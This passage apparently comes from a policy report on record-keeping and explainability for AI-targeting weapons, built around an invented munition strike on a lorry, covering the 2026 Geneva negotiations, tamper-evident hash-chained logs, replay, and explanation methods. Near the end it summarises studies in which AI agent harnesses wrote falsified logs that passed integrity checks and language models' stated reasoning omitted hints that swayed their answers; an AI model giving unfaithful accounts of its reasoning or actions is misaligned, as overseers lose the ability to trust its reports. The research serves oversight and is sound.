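An armed force can't meet the condition just by appointing an officer to sign for everything, because the officer must be able to understand the system. But "in a position to understand" is a loose phrase, which could make the condition too easy to meet. A force could argue that anyone with access to a 900-page manual qualifies. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the person did anything wrong, since a planner may understand a risk and reasonably accept it.

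### How far traceability should reach

Some defence researchers argue that armed forces should not treat explainability and traceability as absolute requirements, mainly because a network that nobody can explain may recognise launchers better than a simpler model whose steps people can follow. They reason that an explanation is useful mainly after a mistake, and a less accurate weapon makes more mistakes. They also worry that an enemy who obtains a detailed account of what the classifier responds to can disguise launchers or build better decoys. They add that people can reasonably trust a system they can't explain, as some radiologists do, if it has a long record of good results.

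These arguments are stronger against demanding explanations than against keeping records. Recording a classifier's hash and threshold does not make it less accurate. Secrecy is a reason to restrict who may read the log, though the force must protect any copy on a munition that the enemy could capture. The argument from trust depends on traceability, because nobody can establish a record of good results without comparing the system's identifications with what the targets turned out to be.

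The claim that explainable models are generally less accurate is also disputed. The trade-off is plausible for images, but a force should measure it for its own task. If the explainable model would wrongly attack 25 vehicles a season and the opaque one 19, the case for using the opaque one is strong, provided its logs are complete. The researchers see a better case for explanations when a system devises its own tactics. The law of war allows decoys but forbids killing an enemy by pretending to surrender, so people need to understand how such a system deceives the enemy.

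### What states have promised

The US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is "traceable". Its Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, deals with autonomy in weapons. NATO's members agreed on a principle of "explainability and traceability" in October 2021. The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its internal rules on dependable AI, in November 2024.

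| Document | What it requires | Whom it binds | What a reviewer could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI principles | Staff who understand the technology, and auditable methods, data sources and documentation | US defence staff, as policy | Whether the documentation exists |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior approval of many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and new tests after changes | US defence staff, though officials can waive the senior approval in urgent cases | Signed approvals, waivers and dated test reports |
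| NATO principle | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nobody in law, since it is a political commitment | Very little without national rules |
| JSP 936 | Senior officers responsible for AI, and assessments of ethical risk | British defence staff | Who held the post, and when they assessed the risk |

Despite its name, the American traceability principle mainly concerns whether the relevant staff understand the technology. The word "appropriately" weakens the NATO principle, since a government could decide that the appropriate level of understanding for a neural network is very low. None of the five British principles that JSP 936 puts into practice is called traceability, and the closest is "Understanding".

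The directive is the easiest to check. If the invented force followed it, the reviewer could ask for the test report on version 4.2 and see whether it was dated before the mission. But none of the four documents sets out what a weapon must record about each engagement, so a force could comply with all of them and still keep only the score of 0.83.

The lorry driver's family also cannot enforce internal rules. A commander can discipline an officer who ignores them, and a ministry can rewrite them without consulting anyone outside it. Treaties are harder to change. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to verify targets and review new weapons, but neither duty mentions logs.

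### The Geneva text

The Geneva expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a paragraph. Earlier drafts of its text mentioned traceability, but the December 2025 draft does not contain the word. That draft does require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law of war. Investigators could hardly do this without records, but the draft does not require states to keep any.

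The draft of 7 July 2026 again included traceability. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The ICRC called on states to keep this paragraph, arguing that it helps put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

When states debated the paragraph on 2 September, Mexico, Peru and Spain supported a reference to traceability. The United Kingdom suggested referring only to explainability but did not object to keeping traceability if the text linked the two. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the disputed terms.

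In the same United Nations transcript, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most practical proposal. They said in a joint statement that traceability was perhaps the least represented of the four concepts in the rest of the text. They wanted to add a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", sufficient to review how the weapons functioned. A reviewer could check compliance with that sentence much more easily than with the word "traceable", but each state would still decide whether a sufficient log includes the vehicles that the weapon rejected.

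The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft the next day. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he kept the paragraph with the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they meant in that context. But he cut the paragraph on investigations down to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Utrecht University had wanted that paragraph to include the duty to keep logs.

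The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after the chair stopped the clock so the talks could continue into the night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

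The chair described the adopted text to a preparatory committee a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The text's measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair did not mention traceability, but summarized the whole text in a few sentences, so the adopted text may still contain the word.

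France told the committee that the adopted text leaves out legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical implementation of accountability. The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

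The limit on changing mission parameters may have been among the provisions dropped late in the negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a clause on mission parameters only hours before the text was adopted. Türkiye also said for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. Other states could take the same position if outside investigators asked to see the images used to train a classifier.

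In November, the treaty's review conference agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, under which the expert group can recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The elements agreed in September do not bind any state.

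## Whether the record can be trusted and replayed

Most of what a reviewer can learn about the lorry strike comes from the mission log, so flaws in the log limit the review. A log is complete if it contains everything the munition should have recorded. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since the munition wrote it. It is reproducible if engineers who run the recorded inputs through the same software get the recorded outputs. A log can have one of these properties and lack another; for example, a complete log may be impossible to replay.

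### Gaps in the log

The explosion that destroyed the lorry also destroyed the munition's memory. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (Aljohani, Mukkamalai and Olariu, 2024) proposes a drone that avoids this problem by returning after its mission. It stores its sensor data and manoeuvres in a tamper-proof box on board, seldom uses its radio and passes on its mission data once it is back. If the invented munition can also fly back when it finds nothing to attack, the force will have full footage of those flights, but only what the munition transmitted from flights that ended in a strike.

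A two-hour flight recorded at ten 2-megabyte frames a second produces 144 gigabytes of footage, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The radio link, at 5 megabits per second, could send only 4.5 gigabytes during the flight, about 3 per cent of the footage, even without enemy jamming.

| What the force keeps | Amount | What a reviewer would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every full frame, in the munition's memory | 144 GB | Everything, if the munition explodes |
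| Scores, positions and small cut-outs of vehicles, sent throughout the flight | 3.2 GB | The surroundings |
| Compressed video at a fiftieth of its original size, with scores and positions, sent throughout the flight | 3.2 GB | Fine detail and the exact images that the classifier scored |
| Full frames from the 41 seconds before the strike | 0.82 GB | The rejected vehicles and the earlier search |

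Full frames from around the engagement would be the best evidence of the strike itself, but sending them over the link would take about 22 minutes. Keeping only these frames suits a drone that fires a missile and flies home with its memory intact.

Compressed video would show the irrigation ditches, but compression can shift the classifier's scores. A cut-out of 80 by 80 pixels can be sent over the link uncompressed, so engineers can later rerun the classifier on exactly the same input. Cut-outs with an occasional full frame are probably still the best choice for this munition, and the full frames would give the reviewer three or four views of the lorry's surroundings.

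The launcher can also keep a copy of every file the crew loaded into the munition and every message the munition sent or received. If the launcher's connection to headquarters fails, it can store the data and forward it later. But it cannot store entries that a jammed munition never sent, so the munition should keep those and transmit them when the link returns. After 30 seconds of jamming, the munition would need just over a minute to catch up using the link's spare capacity. Designers could prevent it from attacking until it had caught up, but the enemy could then protect its own launchers by jamming the link.

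*Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) recommends making the level of detail in the log adjustable, so that logging doesn't fill the downlink or drain the power supply. If operators can reduce the detail, the log must record who did so and when.

### How a reviewer can find gaps

Designers can number the entries and have the munition write one every second, even when nothing has happened. A reviewer can then see that entries are missing, but not why. If the link failed for four of the supervisor's 15 seconds, the munition's log might lack an abort command that the supervisor did send, so the reviewer would have to check the launcher's copy.

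*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a similar case. A firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. No approval survives for one email, but the server that should have held it has lost its log for that hour. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. The lost log counts as a separate failure of record-keeping.

Numbering can't reveal a mission that has no log. To find one, a reviewer needs a second record that neither the weapon nor its operators write. Suppose the depot issued 80 munitions during the season and took back 12, and the logs cover 64 strikes. Four munitions are then unaccounted for, and they may have crashed or hit something that nobody recorded. Investigators can also look for other copies of the data. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a study of drone forensics, notes that captured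 network traffic can lead them to other devices and servers that hold flight data.

Missing records affect some claims more than others. If the force says a supervisor could have aborted every strike, one authenticated log of a strike made while the communication link was down disproves it, no matter how many other logs are missing. To support the claim, the force would need to account for every strike, including any by the 4 missing munitions.

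### The hash chain

Suppose an officer who fears blame opens the log after the strike and changes the lorry's score from 0.83 to 0.93. A hash chain can expose this. For each entry, the software computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the text of entry number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_i is the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built the logging software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* this way.

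The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threshold set to 0.80 | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Lorry scores 0.83 (changed to 0.93) | 7e09 | d5b2 |
| 3. Alert sent to supervisor | 19f6 | 60ae |
| 4. No abort received, attack begins | c3d8 | 8b17 |

If the officer changes only the score, a checker who recomputes the second fingerprint gets d5b2, but the log has 7e09. An officer with full control of the file can also replace the later fingerprints so that the altered chain is consistent. A checker can then detect the fraud only if someone other than the officer has kept the last original fingerprint, c3d8.

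Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the officer deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the checker knows where the log should end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for software that screens genetic designs, therefore lets the checker supply the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from an outside source. The munition could transmit both every second in less than 300 bits, a negligible share of its link's capacity.

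### Signatures, time and outside custody

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who wrote an entry. To show that, the munition needs to sign each entry digitally with a secret key, and reviewers check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows only that the writer had the secret key, so a technician who copied the key could sign false entries.

The log also needs a reliable clock. Aljohani and colleagues note that a drone's clock drifts from the control centre's and needs periodic correction by satellite. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million would be only 0.14 seconds out after two hours, so a wrongly set clock is a greater danger. An outside timestamping service can sign an entry's fingerprint with its own time. This proves that the entry existed by then, but not that the munition wrote it when the event happened.

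Who keeps the outside copies matters as much as the cryptography. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud service checks the integrity of its customers' logs, but that this assurance fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The armed force is a party to a dispute about the lorry, so it should send the fingerprints on the day of the mission to a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or a parliamentary inspector.

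The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the log if the software adds a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, an outsider who had two successive fingerprints could guess a short entry such as "threshold 0.80", hash the guess and see whether the result matched.

### What an intact log does not prove

An intact hash chain can still preserve false information. If a dirty lens blurred the pipes, the chain preserves the blurred image and the score of 0.83 exactly as they were logged. The chain also cannot show that the munition logged every event, because an event that was never logged has no hash.

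In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents that write computer code. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, also writes the log. They made one harness write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out one of the AI model's replies in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed its check every time.

Logs also had gaps when no deception was involved. One widely used harness accepts only one command at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and logged neither the commands nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of the harness's 28 logs in one set of runs lacked commands that the model had sent. A weapon's console could have the same problem if it discarded an alert because the screen was busy and logged only the alerts it displayed.

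Comparing a log with a second record reveals alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. In the same study, three people read each altered log, and a majority noticed the alteration in 37 per cent of cases. Among AI readers that rejected few unaltered logs, the best detected about half of the alterations. Comparing each log with a separate record of the messages between harness and model exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The study concerned coding agents, but a munition's log has the same weakness if nothing else records the events. The launcher could provide the second record by logging every message sent over the radio link, though this would miss anything that happened only inside the munition.

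### Why the same image can get two scores

Suppose engineers run the same image of the lorry through the classifier twice and get scores of 0.81 and then 0.79. With a threshold of 0.80, the munition would attack on the first run but not on the second.

Such differences can begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a calculator that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A neural network adds up millions of numbers, and a graphics chip divides the work among many units that may finish in a different order each time.

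Rounding alone usually changes a score only many decimal places in, but it can matter more if it changes an earlier choice. Suppose the detector draws two overlapping boxes around the lorry, with confidences that differ only in the seventh decimal place, and keeps the one with the higher confidence. A rounding difference can change which box it keeps. If one box includes the ends of the pipes and the other cuts them off, the classifier may well give 0.81 for the first and 0.79 for the second.

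| Cause of a different score | What the force must keep or fix |
| --- | --- |
| Sums in a varying order | Settings that fix the order, and a computer of the same model as the munition's |
| Coarser arithmetic on the munition than in the laboratory | The converted classifier that the munition carried, as well as the engineers' original |
| Deliberate random steps in the software | The seed, which is the number that starts the random sequence |
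| A tracker that remembers earlier frames | The tracker's state at the first recorded frame, and the time of every later frame |
| Compressed or missing images | The exact images that the software processed |

Fixing the order of the sums can slow the software down, and designers may not accept that on a small chip. The force could still fix the order for a replay in the laboratory, but the munition may have used a different order.

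Exact replay is possible under good conditions. Zhao kept every supporting program at a fixed version for a benchmark on AI agents, and a rerun on a fresh installation matched the original output byte for byte. That benchmark applied rules to configuration files and took about a second, whereas a neural network that processes images on a specialized chip is harder to reproduce.

Before changing anything, the reviewer should check that the replay reproduces the log. If the classifier gives the 410 cut-outs of the lorry the same scores as in the log, engineers can then test whether the previous version, 4.1, would also have led to an attack. If the replayed scores vary between 0.79 and 0.84 from run to run, the decision may have depended on chance, and comparing two versions would require many runs of each. The cut-outs are enough to test the classifier, but engineers would need the full frames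 to test why the detector drew the box where it did.

When only compressed images survive, the force can measure how much compression changes the scores by taking full footage from munitions that returned and scoring it before and after compression. If compression shifts scores by up to 0.02, the force cannot conclude from a replayed score of 0.81 that the munition's own score reached 0.80.

### The USS Vincennes

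On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter. In the last half-minute before deciding to fire, the captain heard reports that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them three days after the shootdown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar measured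 its altitude at 13,500 feet at that moment, and the aircraft's transmitter had reported 12,900 feet three seconds earlier.

Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one testified, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The investigators found that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, while it was falling towards the sea. The false altitude had already entered the written record through the ship's report that day, which described an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also first told the public that the airliner had been diving.

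The tapes also helped explain the identification. An operator had seen a radio code that Iranian F-14s used, but the tapes held only a civilian code for the airliner. They showed that the operator had selected the airliner at take-off and left the selection unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The device that read the codes did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it probably kept reading codes near the airfield and picked up one from a military aircraft on the ground.

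There is less reason than usual for caution about this evidence, even though the Navy alone held it and it concerned the Navy's own ship. The tapes contradicted the Navy's first account, and the crew of another American ship, the Sides, also saw the airliner climbing. Altitude is also a simple measurement, and two instruments agreed on it here. A classifier's score of 0.83, by contrast, is an interpretation, so a reviewer who trusts the log over a witness on the time of an alert should not automatically trust it over a witness on what the lorry looked like.

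Even these tapes were incomplete. The laboratory could not extract data from the display system, so nobody could determine what the captain and two senior officers had done at their consoles. The investigators had no tapes from other ships and no flight recorder from the airliner.

They also could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Their report mentions stress and the possibility that an operator confused altitude with range. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a later explanation. Aegis had first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

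The timeline in the Fogarty report fits this account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected track 4474, then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The inquiry concluded that no confusion had arisen from two aircraft sharing a number at the same time, but reusing a number later is a different problem. A force should therefore keep the raw record after an investigation closes, since later reviewers may ask questions the first ones didn't.

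Crowe and the defence secretary also watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of Aegis. The tapes had already established that the aircraft was climbing, but the reconstruction gave Crowe ideas for making a climb harder to miss. He thought the system should separate crucial information from the rest and show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

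### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Airliners carry recorders with armoured memory that keep at least 25 hours of flight data. Under international rules, the state where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, which aims to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that these recorders are valuable because they are independent, since the manufacturer seals them and independent investigators open them. It compares a log written by an operator's own software to a logbook kept by the crew, who may be honest but whose word the record still depends on.

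A munition can't carry the armour that protects an aircraft's flight recorder. A crash-proof recorder weighs several kilograms, more than some small loitering munitions, and it would sit next to a warhead. Independent oversight is easier to adopt, because an outside body could inspect the logging software before the force uses it and hold cryptographic fingerprints of the logs afterwards.

Recorders in automated cars are closer to what a munition could carry. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation. The entries take up little space and help to establish whether the driver or the software was in control. But the regulation does not require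 the car to store camera images, so investigators may be unable to tell what the software took an obstacle for. A munition with a similar recorder would log the alert and the lack of an abort, but it would record nothing about the pipes.

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, as Zhao notes. The act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

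### Keeping the log secret

Keeping detailed logs on board is risky because some munitions fail to explode, and an enemy who recovered one could use its log to disguise launchers. Encryption removes most of this risk. The munition can encrypt each entry with a public key while the matching private key stays at headquarters, so nothing stored on the munition can decrypt the log.

The enemy might still extract the keys that the munition uses to authenticate its entries. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a defence that takes little computation. The machine derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one. Nobody can work backwards from a later key to an earlier one, so an enemy who captures the machine can forge new entries, but cannot read the earlier ones or change them without detection. The reviewers need the first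 key to check the log, so the force must store it somewhere safe.

Encrypting the log doesn't protect the classifier, because the munition has to be able to run it. An enemy who extracts the classifier can run it on photographs of its own launchers under different covers and see which covers keep the score below 0.80. The log adds to this risk only if the force protects it less well than the classifier.

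Publishing the log is a separate problem, because courts and families may want to see it while the same munitions are still in use. The force can release the fingerprints at once and the contents later, when it has retired the profile. If it rewrites the log in the meantime, the contents will no longer match the fingerprints. Cleared reviewers should have full access from the start. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that outsiders could receive signed references and short summaries, which let them check that a record exists and is intact without reading it.

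The delay still hurts the driver's family. It also lets the force postpone publication indefinitely, as the Pentagon's still unpublished report on Minab suggests. An outside body should therefore set the release date and hold copies of the encrypted log and its key, so that the force can't keep the log secret permanently by losing the key.

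## What makes a machine's identification comprehensible to a reviewer

With an intact log and an exact replay, a reviewer can establish that the classifier scored the lorry 0.83 and would do so again, but not why. An identification is comprehensible to a reviewer if they can understand from the record why the system made it. This depends on the reviewer as well as the record, since a judge may not understand an explanation that satisfies an engineer.

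### Four readers of one strike

In *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), the legal scholars Kwik and Van Engers examine what people need to understand about an AI weapon at each stage, from its development to a trial. The table applies their approach to the lorry, with invented answers.

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | An account that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | What to fix, and in which other munitions | The classifier responds to any row of long tubes, and no training image showed pipes |
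| Commander | Whether and where to use the munition tomorrow | It attacks lorries with long loads, so keep it away from farmland |
| Military lawyer | Whether the planners did everything feasible to verify the target | All the tests took place in a desert, and nobody asked about civilian loads |
| Judge | Whether a particular person knew of the risk | The officer who approved the mission had read a warning about pipes |

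The commander's account does not include how the classifier works. Kwik and Van Engers think it is unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. A commander needs a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave where it will fly, and the people who reviewed it earlier can provide this as a written restriction.

A judge may also need less mathematics than expected. Kwik and Van Engers discuss an American case, decided on appeal in 2017, about a trader whose program placed fake orders to manipulate a market. The court found that he had intended to manipulate it, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for the program to work that way. Intent would have been much harder to prove if he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to place fake orders by itself.

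### Reconstruction and explanation

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that complex AI systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about, Military Times reports. Missing records are one cause, but complete records would not remove the difficulty. Engineers could print every multiplication that the network performed on the image of the lorry to reach 0.83, but the printout would run to millions of lines and would not help any of the four readers.

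In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), the law professor Scott Sullivan gives three reasons why people can't understand a system. Its owners may conceal how it works, the reader may lack technical knowledge, or the system may compute in a way too unlike human thinking for anyone to follow. A security clearance addresses the first problem, and training or an expert adviser addresses the second. The third remains even for an engineer with clearance, and Sullivan considers it the greatest challenge.

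An explanation of the classifier also accounts for only part of the strike. Kwik and Van Engers point out that software for navigation or fuel management can determine how well a weapon identifies targets. If the munition approached from the west to save fuel, the cab may have hidden the open ends of the pipes. An engineer who studied only the classifier would not find out why the munition came from that direction.

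### Four explanation methods

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it affected the score. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the coarser features near the network's output, so it produces soft blobs instead of sharp outlines.

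On the lorry, the map would probably highlight the load. An engineer would then know to look at the load and not the road, but could not tell from the map whether the network had responded to the tubes, the straps or the dark gaps between the pipes. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two maps of one dog photograph look almost alike, although one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". A reviewer should therefore also request the lorry's map for "civilian vehicle", because if it highlights the pipes too, the first map explains very little.

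A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that shows what would have changed the output. Suppose engineers edit the pipes out of the image and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.44. The real empty lorry in the log got a similar score, 0.41, so the missing pipes probably caused the drop, rather than flaws introduced by the editing.

But turning the green cab white lowers the score to 0.78, which is also below the threshold of 0.80. So the munition would not have attacked the lorry if either the pipes or the green paint had been absent. The pipes account for 0.39 of the score and the paint for only 0.05. An armed force that reported only the paint would be giving a true but misleading explanation, so a reviewer should ask for the change in score as well as the change in decision.

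Reviewers can also compare the lorry with similar training images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers before it produces a score, and engineers can search for the training images whose lists are closest to the lorry's. Suppose the closest are nine launchers with lowered tubes and three timber lorries. A judge with no technical training could see the mistake by looking at those pictures. However, the closest images may not be the ones that shaped the result, and finding those is a separate task, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains. The surest check is to retrain the network without the suspected images.

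The last method replaces the network with a simpler stand-in model that behaves similarly for one image. In LIME, a widely used version, engineers divide the picture into regions and make several hundred copies with different regions blanked out. They score every copy, then fit a simple formula to the results. For the lorry, it might be:

score ≈ 0.35 + 0.30 (pipes) + 0.08 (cab) + 0.06 (shadow) + 0.04 (road)

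Each term counts only if its region is visible, and together they add up to 0.83. Anyone can follow this formula, but it describes the stand-in, not the network. It predicts a score of 0.53 without the pipes, but the network gave 0.44. An error of 0.09 is large when the real score was only 0.03 above the threshold.

A related method, SHAP, divides the credit for a score by averaging over the orders in which features could be added. Suppose the lorry scores 0.42 with the pipes gone and the cab white. The credits are then:

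pipes: ½ [(0.83 − 0.44) + (0.78 − 0.42)] = 0.375

green cab: ½ [(0.83 − 0.78) + (0.44 − 0.42)] = 0.035

They add up to 0.41, which is exactly the difference between 0.83 and 0.42.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One checks whether the credits add up to the change in score. SHAP credits always do, by construction, so passing this test is no evidence that the credits for the pipes and the cab are right. Another removes the features with the most credit and measures how far the prediction falls.

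Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones and checked whether the heat maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps even when the network had learned nothing useful. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. Such a method would trace the pipes whatever the munition's classifier had learned.

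The results of sanity checks on heat maps depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested Guided Backpropagation on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. A heat-map method that passes on photographs of animals could therefore fail on lorries seen from above.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the way researchers remove parts of an image can decide whether a map of the important parts seems faithful to the network. They tested such maps for a network that looks for tumours in breast scans, removing parts of each scan in the order the map ranked them. They judged a map more faithful if the network's confidence fell faster. When they painted the removed parts black, average confidence was 0.346 for the best method and 0.355 for a random order, so the maps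 looked almost worthless. When they made the network ignore those parts instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares are unlike anything in a normal scan and probably disrupt the network wherever they are placed.

In the cancer scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse map of its group, yet it was one of the two best methods in the tests. A reviewer who picked the sharpest-looking map would have picked a worse one. The network was right in only 57 per cent of cases, and the study covers a single medical task, so the ranking of methods may not hold for weapons, though the warning about black squares probably does.

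*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that a network may score an altered image by a different internal route from the one it used for the original. If so, the fall from 0.83 to 0.44 would be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how the network scored the original. This is another reason to value the unedited image of the empty lorry in the log.

### When the honest map looks wrong

People can easily reject a faithful explanation of how a network identified a target. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares heat-map methods on radar images of targets. It rates maps higher when they highlight the target, and counts it against Grad-CAM that its maps highlight the background in some images. But if the network used the background to identify those targets, the Grad-CAM maps of those images were faithful.

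A network can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which a modern network scores 99.1 per cent. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in each image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The ground evidently differed enough between types of vehicle for the network to tell many of them apart.

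Shaya retrained the network on the blanked images, so the experiment shows that the background is enough for identification but doesn't show whether a normally trained network relies on it. Shaya cites an earlier study that tested a network already trained on whole images. When the background was blanked, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, but the network had not seen blank areas in training, and they may have caused part of the fall. Because both tests are imperfect, an investigator would do better to run both than to choose one.

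Testing in new landscapes gives clearer evidence that a network can rely on the background. Using a newer set of radar images of civilian vehicles, Shaya trained a network in two simple landscapes and tested it in three cluttered ones. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images from the training landscapes but 22.8 per cent in the cluttered landscapes. A network given only the vehicles reached 30.8 per cent in the cluttered landscapes, so the background had contributed to the first network's errors.

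### Reasons that language models give

Decision-support software can use a language model to rank possible targets and write a paragraph of reasons for each. The paragraph is much easier to read than a heat map, but it may not describe what produced the ranking.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In one version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Anthropic ran hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models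 acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25 per cent of the time.

Which text the force keeps also matters. Many models write long working notes before giving a shorter answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0 per cent of its notes but in none of its answers. The researchers counted keywords, so the figures are approximate, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, a log that holds only the final answer could lack information that a reviewer needs.

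*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect, which a keyword search would wrongly count as honesty. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests the better approach of rerunning the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where the answers start to shift.

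A reviewer could test whether a remark in a request affected a model's ranking by running the request with and without it. Suppose a model ranks 40 sites, and the request mentions that a colonel expects trouble at a pumping station. The reviewer runs the request 50 times with the remark and 50 times without. If the station is among the top five in 41 runs with the remark and in 9 without it, the remark greatly raised the station's ranking, even if every written justification mentions only vehicle tracks. This test is possible only if the force has kept the exact request and the model.

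### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

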